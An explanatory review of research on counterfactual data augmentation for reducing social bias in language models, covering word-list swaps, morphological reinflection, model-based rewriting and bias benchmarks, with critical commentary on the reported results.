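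Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that makes these changes in four steps:

1. **Parse the sentence.** The program finds each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, and draws a tree of the links between words. "El", "alemán" and "experto" all link to "ingeniero".
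2. **Change the noun's tag.** "Ingeniero" goes from masculine singular to feminine singular.
3. **Infer the other tags.** The article and both adjectives should become feminine. "Es" and "muy" have no gender, so they stay as they are.
4. **Reinflect.** A second model produces the right form for each dictionary form and tag, so "experto" with a feminine singular tag becomes "experta".

The third step uses a statistical model called a Markov random field. It gives every possible sequence of tags m a probability proportional to

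∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

with one factor for each link between a word i and the word j it depends on. The score ψ is high when the two tags agree in the way that such words usually do. The program learns it from sentences that linguists have already parsed, so it needs no examples of swapped sentences. The score φ discourages needless changes. It equals a constant α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if it doesn't.

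Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7. Suppose ψ is 20 for a feminine article with a feminine noun and 1 for a masculine article with a feminine noun. Keeping "el" scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, while changing it to "la" scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the article changes. Because the links form a tree, with no loops, the program can find the most probable tags for the whole sentence exactly and quickly.

Native speakers wrote correct swaps for 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. Excluding the nouns the team had changed by hand, the program produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures overstate its performance, because many words needed no change, and even a few handwritten agreement rules scored 86% and 84%. The F1 scores for the tags, 82% and 73%, are more informative. The program rarely changed a tag unnecessarily, but it missed about a quarter of the necessary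 changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. The handwritten rules missed about half in Spanish and 60% in Hebrew.

Some of the misses come from the tree. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), the program may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine, since two nouns joined by "and" don't normally have to agree. To change both, it would need information that they describe the same man. Adding that information would put loops in the tree, and the exact calculation would no longer work. "Alemán" causes another problem, because it can mean a German man or the German language, and only the first meaning should be swapped.

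To test whether the swap reduced stereotyping, the team trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages and compared the log probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". The Spanish results for this phrase show how agreement errors affect a model.

| Training text | "El ingeniero bueno" | "La ingeniera buena" | "El ingeniera bueno" (ungrammatical) |
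|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −27.63 | −31.34 | −32.22 |
| Naive swap | −27.80 | −31.65 | −27.06 |
| Full reinflection | −28.50 | −30.46 | −33.49 |

Values closer to zero mean a more probable phrase. Full reinflection cut the gap between the masculine and feminine phrases from 3.7 to 2.0. The naive swap didn't narrow the gap, and it made the model assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical phrase than to either correct one.

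Across the four languages, reinflection reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Zmigrod and colleagues say it did this without making grammar worse, but their results show that grammar did get worse in Hebrew, where the program was least accurate.

### Maltese, Dutch and other languages since 2025

Reinflection requires a parser and thousands of parsed sentences, and some developers still don't use it. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, translated an English word list into Maltese, a language with extensive gender agreement, and obtained 193 word pairs. They checked 200 of the swapped sentences and found grammatical errors in 25.5%. They had too many sentences to correct by hand, so they trained on them uncorrected.

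The measured bias still fell in one model. CrowS-Pairs tests how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, and the ideal score is 50. A Maltese-only model went from 55.4 to 49.2, while a multilingual model went from 51.2 to 48.8, which is no closer to 50. In the Maltese-only model, the embeddings for a male doctor ("tabib") and a female doctor ("tabiba") remained far apart.

Name swapping has had mixed results outside English. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, used it on English text to train BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words. BERT's associations between women and male-dominated jobs went from negative to slightly positive. But the study only compared the model before and after the extra training, and its text was already balanced between the sexes, so the swap may not have caused all of the change.

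In the bachelor's thesis *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, Nastas (2025) trained one copy of a Dutch BERT on 619 stories told by children and another on the same stories with the gender of names, roles and pronouns swapped. The copy trained on the swapped stories was less biased than the original model on 56 of 100 test sentences, which was not a significant improvement. The copy trained on the unaltered stories was less biased on 62, a significant improvement. The children's stories may already have been less stereotyped than most text. Swapping also introduced errors, such as changing "de jongen" ("the boy") to "de meisje" instead of "het meisje" ("the girl").

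Gender agreement can distort bias tests as well as training data. Bartl and colleagues measured how much a job title raises the probability of a male or female word elsewhere in the sentence. In German, the average was about 2.1 for female words and 1.4 for male words, whether women or men dominated the job. The model was responding to the ending of the job title, since a feminine form such as "Feuerwehrfrau" ("female firefighter") already shows the person's sex. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids this problem in Spanish by blanking out the subject and the job together, so that a model has to choose between "él" with "ingeniero" and "ella" with "ingeniera", which are both grammatical.

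It is less clear that grammatical gender makes models more biased. Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, attribute strong gender bias in Russian to its obligatory endings, as in "он говорил" ("he spoke") and "она говорила" ("she spoke"). But only two of the six models they tested in five languages had their highest gender bias score in Russian. Three scored highest in Thai, one of them narrowly, and one in Chinese, and neither language has grammatical gender of this kind. Zhou and Lu also report that training multilingual models on swapped English text reduced bias in other languages, so a developer can sometimes avoid the grammar altogether.

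Some developers have stopped using fixed word lists for languages with grammatical gender. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) keeps sentence templates for French but uses a language model to fill them, because French nouns, articles and adjectives have to agree.

### What a word list leaves out

A list of pairs relies on every word having exactly one opposite. This excludes non-binary people, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025, Görge and colleagues still used two genders, for practicality and to allow comparison with earlier work. Some words, such as "uterus", have no opposite, and some pairings do harm. Lu and colleagues pair "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as male, although most people now use it for both sexes.

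Race is even harder to handle. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps only the words "black" and "white", with exceptions for phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine". It leaves out names because a language model would have to rewrite every response during training, which would take a lot of computation and could introduce new demographic changes. Names often signal race, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency medicine, draws each replacement name from a pool matched by race as well as gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched names only by frequency and gender-specificity, so their swaps can change a person's apparent race as well as their sex. They suggest that name swaps could also reduce racial bias, but expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

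Age and religion are harder to swap than gender because people seldom mention them without a reason. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he", but a sentence that calls someone a Buddhist is usually about Buddhism. Görge and colleagues had one person check 100 decisions per attribute from a simple list-based program, and the person judged 40% correct for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. When a language model helped choose the words and rejected bad results, these figures rose to 77%, 78% and 46%. But the stricter program altered only 2% of the sentences that mentioned age, and it reduced the imbalance between age groups by 6%, compared with 85% for the simple program.

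Galea and Borg list disability, social class and regional dialect among the biases that researchers have barely explored. A word list would work poorly for these. Dialect shows in a speaker's grammar, spelling and vocabulary rather than in any single word. Disability can affect which events are plausible in a sentence, because someone who uses a wheelchair wouldn't have "run for the bus".

Some words only imply a gender, such as Gonen and Goldberg's examples "receptionist", "hairdresser" and "captain". Swapping "receptionist" for "captain" would change the person's job, so an augmentation program has to leave both words in place and rely on balancing the names and pronouns around them. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-sorting program could learn to favour men from words like these, even if its data contained no "he" or "she".

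## Rewriting text with a trained model

A program that swaps words from a list ignores the rest of the sentence. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that Hall Maudslay and colleagues' name-swapping program turned "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also changed a programmer's name from Laura to Anthony but left him "teaching herself some Python", because "herself" wasn't on the list.

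Several teams have instead trained a model to write the altered copy. They usually train it on many pairs of texts, an original and a version with the attribute changed, until it can produce the second from the first. The model can use the whole sentence to determine what "bachelor" means, and it can change words that nobody listed. But it can also change words that should stay the same. Someone also has to supply the training pairs.

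### Pairs written by people

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 crowd workers to create PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 rewritten passages from books, film reviews, Wikipedia and other sources. One worker marked the words that showed a person's gender, race or age, a second recorded which group each word indicated, and a third rewrote the passage for a new group with as few other changes as possible. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split evenly between race and age. The gender options include "non-binary or underspecified", which most word lists leave out.

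The team then trained BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, on these pairs and called the result the perturber. Its input is a word that picks out the person to change, the target attribute, and the text. Given "she", "man" and the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", it changes "she" to "he" and the first "her" to "his". It keeps the last "her", which can refer to the friend. For the same sentence, one rule-based program produced "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing. Turning the perturber's output into a human's version takes 5.2 word edits on average, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two rule-based programs.

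The perturber also correctly handles some words that have several meanings. When asked to change "old" in "plain old pain" to a child's age, it leaves the phrase unchanged. In another passage, an eleven-year-old narrator is as strong as "most boys my age". A worker asked to make the narrator a young adult changed the age to eighteen but left "boys", while the perturber changed the age to twenty and replaced "boys" with "men".

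The trained model doesn't fully replace the word list. When Qian and colleagues' program rewrites a large collection of text, it still searches for listed words to find people it could change. It then randomly picks one of the words it found and a new attribute, so it changes only one person in each passage.

The human rewrites have many faults of their own. Workers who rewrote the same sentence for the same target agreed on 95% of the words, but when four experts audited 300 passages, they found these problems:

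| Problem | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Changes a fact about the real world | 44.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% |
| Wrong word marked at the first stage | 18.7% |
| Typing errors or unnatural wording | 18.0% |
| Left unchanged when it should have changed | 3.7% |

Two experts read each passage, and a problem counts if either flagged it. Most of the incomplete rewrites missed a pronoun, as in a passage about a medical student that begins with "her second year" and continues with "he".

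The method is expected to change some facts. Changing "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor" makes a sentence false, but any counterfactual about a real person is false. Qian and colleagues accept this and advise against using the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation. Other changes are harder to defend. One worker treated a nationality as a race and turned a Scottish knight at the Battle of Bannockburn into an African American one, and the perturber made him Black. Another rewrite turned "white-trash" into "black-trash", creating a new insult. The team removed 43 passages of this kind.

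### FairBERTa

Qian and colleagues used the perturber to rewrite 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, then trained a language model from scratch on the rewritten text. This model, FairBERTa, has the same design as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. For comparison, they trained a RoBERTa on the original text. They also repeated the experiment with 3 gigabytes of text.

| Measure | RoBERTa, 3 GB | FairBERTa, 3 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
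|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Association tests showing significant bias | 40.6% | 34.4% | 53.1% | 34.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | 56.1 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| Average score on six language tasks | 79.90 | 79.10 | 82.97 | 83.63 |

HolisticBias measures how often a model gives significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in which of two groups they mention. The association tests are like those for word embeddings, and some extend to whole sentences.

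Training on rewritten text reduced accuracy little or not at all, and bias fell on the first two measures. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger FairBERTa did worse than RoBERTa, mostly because the score for age rose from 49.4 to 60.9. The team suggests that age is difficult because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". The gains may also be modest because the program changed only one person per passage.

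Developers can also rewrite text later, when they fine-tune a language model for a particular task. Qian and colleagues rewrote the training examples for several tasks and kept the original labels. An expert relabelled 125 of the rewritten examples and agreed with the original label on 116. Most of the disagreements came from errors in the original data. But rewriting can make a label wrong when the task depends on a contrast between people. For example, "John saw his aunt" doesn't imply "John saw his uncle". If the program changes the aunt into a man, both sentences say "uncle", so the first now implies the second and the original label is wrong.

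The team then counted how often a classifier's answer changed when the perturber rewrote the test example. For the models pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text, after ordinary training on the task, the answer changed 5.7% of the time for RoBERTa and 4.7% for FairBERTa, averaged over five tasks. (The paper gives FairBERTa's average as 6.2%, but its figures for the five tasks average 4.7%.) Training on rewritten task examples lowered both rates to 3.3%. On average, pretraining on rewritten text gave no further reduction once the task examples were rewritten too, although FairBERTa did better on some tasks. As with Lu and colleagues' bias score, the same program made the training and test examples, which favours the method.

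### Pairs made automatically

PANDA took five months to collect and covers only English. Tokpo and Calders wanted to avoid human rewriting, so they built their pairs by repairing the output of a word-list program:

1. Swap the gendered words and names in Wikipedia text using Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list.
2. Run ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that have been replaced, and blank out any word that looks out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy".
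3. Have BART fill the blanks from the context.
4. Discard the result if a classifier still assigns it the original gender.

They then trained another copy of BART on the surviving pairs by minimising

loss = L(text) + L(gender)

The first term is high when the model assigns a low probability to the repaired text. The second is high when a separate classifier still detects the original gender in the output.

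*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automated the word list. The user supplies a single pair, "she" and "he". The program collects BERT's embeddings of both words wherever they occur, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and uses it to find other gendered words. A second network then converts each word's embedding into a form whose first few numbers hold the gender information. The program replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender and converts the embedding back, which gives the word's counterpart.

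FairFlow found the pair "uncle" and "aunt" this way, and also "beautiful" and "handsome", which a list of family words and titles would miss. It also paired "Jesus" with "Mary" and "human" with "female". The last pairing treats "human" as a male word, which must have come from the program's data.

Both studies tested the method on short biographies and on online comments labelled as toxic or not. The biography task was to tell whether someone worked in a male-dominated or female-dominated job. In most cases, the researchers deliberately unbalanced the training data to make bias easier to detect. The table gives the difference between men and women in the true positive rate, which is the share of positive cases a classifier identifies correctly.

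| Training data | Biographies, 2023 (points) | Comments, 2023 (points) | Biographies, 2024 (points) | Comments, 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10.5 | 94.0 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Word-list swaps, names included | 4.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Model trained on repaired swaps | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| FairFlow with its own word list | not tested | not tested | 5.7 | 4.0 |

A gap of 94 points means that the untreated classifier relied almost entirely on gender. Every method looks good compared with that, and the trained models only slightly beat the word list on biographies. On comments, the word list did better than the trained models in 2023 and slightly worse in 2024. The 2024 test had only about 1,000 comments, so half a point amounts to one or two of them. FairFlow's automatic list saves work, but it did no better than the handmade one.

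The improvement in fluency is clearer. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural wording. In the 2023 study, it was 93 for the trained model's comments and 110 for the word-list swaps. This improvement depended on repairing the pairs first, because a model trained on unrepaired swaps reproduced their mistakes, including the leftover "herself".

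But the repairs can introduce errors that are harder to notice. One biography describes a woman with a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. In the copy about a man, the word-list program changed both to "Spinster" degrees, which any reader would spot. The trained model restored the first to a Bachelor's degree but made the second a Master's. The resulting sentence reads well, but it gives the man a higher qualification than the woman had.

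### Editing the representation and decoding it

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, avoid pairs altogether. They use an encoder, a language model that turns a text s into a list of numbers, and change the gender in those numbers rather than in the words. A second model then turns the altered numbers back into text. The result, which they call a string counterfactual, is

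s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

where enc is the encoder, f is the change and enc⁻¹ is the decoder. The decoder works by trial and error. It guesses a text, encodes the guess, compares the result with the target numbers and revises the guess, up to 20 times.

The team tried three versions of f. LEACE removes gender information so that a linear classifier can't predict gender better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC shifts and rescales the numbers for one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other. MiMiC+ does the same, then shifts them further in the same direction by twice the distance between the two averages. If the average man's biography is at 0 on a line and the average woman's is at 1, MiMiC moves a biography from 0 to 1, and MiMiC+ moves it to 3.

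They tested the copies on Bias in Bios, the dataset of online biographies that Tokpo and Calders also used, this time with all 28 of its professions. The measure of bias again starts from true positive rates. If a classifier recognises 90% of male surgeons and 75% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 15 points. The overall figure combines the gaps g₁ to g_K for the K professions:

overall gap = √((g₁² + g₂² + … + g_K²) / K)

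Squaring gives large gaps more weight.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Overall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Originals decoded without any change to gender | 81.52 | 13.69 |
| Originals with overt gender markers removed | 85.33 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE copies | 86.59 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC copies | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ copies | 85.76 | 10.59 |

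Adding MiMiC+ copies reduced the gap to 10.59 points, about a quarter less than with the originals alone. Only MiMiC+ did better than removing markers such as pronouns, although Avitan and colleagues write that augmentation in general does. The other two versions did worse. The lead of MiMiC+ over removal was only 0.6 points, averaged over three training runs, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The experiment did not include a word-list swap for comparison, so it can't show whether the added complexity was worthwhile.

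### The biography of Barry Wax

One original text describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues" and made a list of top lawyers for 2017–2018. A word-list program would change "he" and perhaps "Barry". MiMiC instead produced a Ms. Wax who made the list in 2016 and whose practice covers employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. MiMiC+ produced a Ms. Barry who practises "all areas of family law", including child custody.

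Lists of gendered words don't include cues like family law, which the decoder added because the encoder associates it with women. The same thing happened across the dataset. When MiMiC changed men into women, "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common, while "domestic" and "maternal" became more common. When it changed women into men, "developer" and "managers" became more common. These words are proxies for gender, so changing them addresses bias that remains after swapping pronouns.

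The claim that Wax practises family law is not in the original. The copy breaks the second condition for a valid counterfactual because it changes facts that his sex did not cause, and the details it invents are stereotypes. The date also changed, but the decoder may have caused that, since it often alters numbers and places even without a gender edit.

In other biographies, the stereotype affects the correct label. Rewriting turned a man with "the professional credentials of MD" into a woman with those of an RN, a registered nurse. It turned a male paediatrician into a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners, though it kept the title "Dr." If the original label was "physician", it no longer fits either rewritten biography.

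The stereotypes may be part of why the method works. MiMiC+ produced the most stereotyped copies and the largest reduction in the gap. A classifier trained on text about male engineers that has been rewritten in stereotypically feminine language, but is still labeled "engineer", should be less likely to treat such language as evidence against engineering. A model trained to write text would have no such label, so the copies would only give it more examples of women in family law and nursing.

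### Checking the copies

The most direct way to check rewritten text is to have people read it. Avitan and colleagues had crowd workers judge samples of 100 biographies. The workers judged 10% of the subjects in men's biographies to be female before MiMiC changed the gender, and 86% after. LEACE was supposed to remove gender, but workers found the gender unclear in only 8% of the women's biographies it changed and judged 66% to be about men. When MiMiC changed a woman's biography into a man's, workers found the original easier to read in 71% of cases and the rewrite easier in 21%.

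Automatic checks take less effort but can miss serious errors. A gender classifier can confirm that the gender has changed, but it would not detect the man's extra Master's degree. Perplexity can be misleading too. When Avitan and colleagues decoded biographies without changing the gender, average perplexity fell from 22.6 to 18.2, so by this measure the text was more natural than the originals. Yet a classifier trained on it was five points less accurate, presumably because the decoder had lost details about people's jobs.

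A developer can also discard texts that are hard to change. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses gender edits because Bias in Bios has too few male paralegals, with 173 men and 973 women in its training data. The paper's test set includes only the 291 paralegal biographies that contain no explicit job keyword and that its editor could write in male, female and gender-neutral versions. This removes failed edits, but also the biographies in which gender is hardest to separate from the rest of the text.

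Language models now do some of the checking. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) mainly tests models with edited photographs, but it also needed biographies that gave no hint of the person's identity. GPT-5.2 read the generated biographies and had to quote the words behind each problem it reported. It found demographic clues in 5% and stereotyped language in none. The second figure could be too low, because a language model may overlook stereotypes it shares with the model that wrote the text.

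### Asking a language model for the copy

A large language model can often write a counterfactual from an instruction alone, with no special training. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT generally did this well, changing "Miss Earth" to "Mr. Earth" and "most beautiful girls" to "most handsome guys", but that it sometimes skipped names, especially those of public figures. A small Llama model was less reliable. When asked to replace Catholicism with Islam in a sentence about a man who had left the Orthodox church, it wrote that he "converted from Islam to Islam".

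More natural copies can reduce bias less than simple word swaps. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) starts from a classifier that was 98.6% accurate on examples about men and 91.3% accurate on examples about women. Adding copies with the pronouns swapped cut the gap to 0.7 points and gave an overall accuracy of 95.6%. Adding text written by a language model raised overall accuracy to 99.1% but left a gap of 1.9 points, now in favour of women.

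Görge and colleagues limit their language model to small tasks, such as choosing a replacement word and rejecting bad results, so that it has less chance to add its own bias. Before any swap, a filter removes sentences containing years or political keywords, which should prevent most cases like King Victor. To keep the text varied, the program picks 20% of the replacement words at random from the list. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also aims to make copies that fit their context.

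When a language model does the whole rewrite, the developer must describe what should change and what should stay. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes instructions for phrases that state two attributes. Changing the gender in "a gay man" should give "a gay woman", and changing the sexual orientation should give "a straight man".

Partners raise the same problem less visibly. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tests models on forum posts whose authors ask whether they behaved badly. Its instructions generally require the author's wife to become a husband if the author changes from a man to a woman, while bystanders stay as they are. Qian and colleagues instead told their workers to change only one person, so they count "he saw his wife" as an error if the original was "she saw her husband". Their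 rule changes a straight person's apparent sexual orientation, which the first rule preserves by changing the partner too.

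## Testing whether the effect lasts in BERT, GPT-2 and later models

Lu, Qian and their colleagues made some of their test examples the same way as their training data. Their results would be more convincing if the method also reduced bias on tests that other people designed. Researchers have mostly checked this on pretrained language models, which have learned from large amounts of general text. Developers usually fine-tune these models on examples of a particular task, so altered copies can go into the general text, the task examples or both.

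### Intrinsic and extrinsic tests

An intrinsic test examines the pretrained model itself, usually by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different sentences. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had American crowd workers write sentences with a blank and three possible answers. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the answers are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). Other items offer a choice of follow-up sentences instead of words. The stereotype score s is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

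A model that chose at random would also score 50, which is why StereoSet includes the nonsense answers. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a sensible answer to a nonsensical one. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

combined score = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A random model gets 50, and a model that always prefers the stereotype gets 0.

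CrowS-Pairs, also used by Qian and colleagues and by Galea and Borg, is simpler because it has no nonsense option. The sentences in each pair differ in a few words. For example, one pair consists of "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence about people who live in mansions.

An extrinsic test measures mistakes on a task, such as the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognises their profession from a biography. These mistakes are closer to the harm that developers want to prevent. However, Nadeem and colleagues point out that bias in the pretrained model is hard to separate from bias in the task's training data.

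### Swapped text in BERT and GPT-2

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a large version of BERT on gender-swapped text and evaluated it with both kinds of test. They compared it with ordinary BERT and with a version trained with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Zero is the ideal score on every test.

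| Test | Ordinary BERT | More dropout | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Filling blanks, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The first two rows are intrinsic measures. BERT completes sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the score is the average number of answers per template that depend significantly on gender. The similarity test checks whether the model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and how strongly such differences correlate with women's share of each job. The pronoun test does the same for the model's tendency to link "she" to a job. The last row measures how steeply the gap between men and women in how often the model recognises a person's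 profession from their biography changes with women's share of that profession.

Swapping nearly eliminated the associations with gendered nouns, leaving scores similar to those of random groupings of the words, which reached 0.1. It had little effect on associations with names and did not improve results on the biographies test. Its advantage over dropout was that it reduced accuracy at resolving pronouns only from 93% to 92%, while dropout reduced it to 88%.

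In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) extended the comparison to race and religion. They continued training existing models on Wikipedia sentences with words swapped, for example "church" for "mosque". The table shows scores before and after this training for small versions of BERT and GPT-2. The association tests are the sentence version of the Word Embedding Association Test, for which a score of zero is ideal.

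| Attribute | Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Association tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 60.3 → 59.6 | 57.3 → 56.1 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 62.7 → 64.0 | 56.9 → 56.9 | 0.11 → 0.48 |
| Race | BERT | 57.0 → 56.7 | 62.3 → 56.7 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| Race | GPT-2 | 58.9 → 57.3 | 59.7 → 60.7 | 0.45 → 0.14 |
| Religion | BERT | 59.7 → 58.4 | 62.9 → 60.0 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 63.3 → 63.6 | 62.9 → 51.4 | 0.38 → 0.14 |

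BERT improved on all three tests for race and religion, though often only slightly. GPT-2 did not improve on all three tests for any attribute, and it got worse on two of them for gender. Some of these changes also reflect only a few test examples. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so BERT's improvement of 2.9 points amounts to three pairs.

The biggest improvement, GPT-2's 11-point drop on religion, may have had little to do with swapping. Meade and colleagues also continued training the models on Wikipedia with more dropout and no swaps. GPT-2 trained this way scored 52.4 on the same test, and its association scores were within 0.03 of the swapped version's for all three attributes. Much of the change in GPT-2 therefore probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia.

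Self-Debias, the most consistent method in the comparison, doesn't change the training data. It prompts a model to produce discriminatory text, notes which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output. It improved every StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score for BERT and GPT-2. But it leaves the model unchanged, so it can't help a developer who wants to fine-tune the model as a classifier.

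### The cost in language quality

Training on swapped sentences can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In Meade and colleagues' experiment on gender, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30.2 to 35.3. BERT's fell from 4.5 to 4.1, perhaps because of its additional training on Wikipedia, the source of the test text. After fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, though, the GPT-2 trained on swapped sentences had an average score of 74.2, compared with 73.0 for the original, and BERT's average barely changed.

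*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* attributes the loss to swapped sentences that differ too much from the text on which the model was pretrained. Its method, Context-CDA, tries to make them more natural:

1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Have a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rephrase each swapped sentence with more context.
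3. Measure how uncertain the smaller target model is about each result.
4. Discard the 30% with the most uncertainty and fine-tune the target model on the rest.

The third step uses semantic entropy. The program samples several rephrasings of a sentence and groups those that mean the same thing, which it checks by testing whether each implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes

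uncertainty ≈ −(1/n) Σ log p(Cⱼ)

where C₁ to Cₙ are the groups. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1 and the uncertainty is 0. With four equally likely meanings, it is about 1.4. Grouping by meaning prevents a sentence from counting as uncertain merely because there are many ways to word it.

| Model | Training | StereoSet | Language score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs |
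|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None added | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None added | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Plain swapping reduced BERT's language score so much that its combined score fell below the untreated model's. Context-CDA recovered most of the loss in both models. The paper reports that Context-CDA also beat plain swapping on language and combined scores in DistilBERT, T5 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

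The improvement in bias is smaller. Context-CDA's stereotype scores were only about one point better than plain swapping's. On CrowS-Pairs, plain swapping brought GPT-2 closer to 50, although the paper describes Context-CDA as better on every intrinsic measure. In six extrinsic tests, three with BERT and three with GPT-2, Context-CDA did better than plain swapping in one and about as well in the other five.

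The researchers chose the 30% cutoff using the same intrinsic tests they report success on, which may make the results look slightly too good. They also did not fine-tune a model on unswapped commentary, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from swapping.

### Cleaner data and the models trained on it

Görge and colleagues did include this control. Their program removed about 13,000 sentences with strong stereotypes. It also replaced male words with female ones, because 72% of the gendered words in the original text were male, 22 percentage points above an even split. Simple list-based swaps reduced this gap to 12 points, and stricter swaps, which a language model checked, reduced it to 8.

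By this measure the data was much cleaner. The team then fine-tuned models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters on it and, separately, on a similar amount of unaltered text. They note that many earlier studies compared a treated model only with the original, which does not account for the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1.

| Fine-tuned on | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Women's share, typically male jobs | Women's share, typically female jobs | HellaSwag accuracy |
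|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1 | 0.112 | 21% | 71% | 60.0% |
| Unaltered text | 60.3 | 0.016 | 20% | 60% | 53.6% |
| Simple swaps | 63.1 | 0.056 | 64% | 85% | 54.0% |
| Stricter swaps | 62.5 | 0.077 | 47% | 74% | 54.6% |

BBQ contains questions that the text doesn't answer and measures whether the model responds with a stereotype, so the ideal score is zero. The next two columns give the share of gendered words that were female in 2,000 completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a ...", and 50% would be even. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

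Both kinds of swap seem to have reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ compared with the original model, but the control, trained on unaltered text, did better on both. On CrowS-Pairs, the swaps did better than the control in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. Cleaner data therefore did not reliably produce less biased models on the standard tests. The loss in language quality also came from fine-tuning rather than swapping, since HellaSwag accuracy fell most with unaltered text.

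Swapping did affect the completions. After the stricter swaps, the share of women in typically male jobs was close to half, while unaltered text made no difference. But the share of women also rose in typically female jobs, where it was already too high, going from 78% to 95% in the smallest model.

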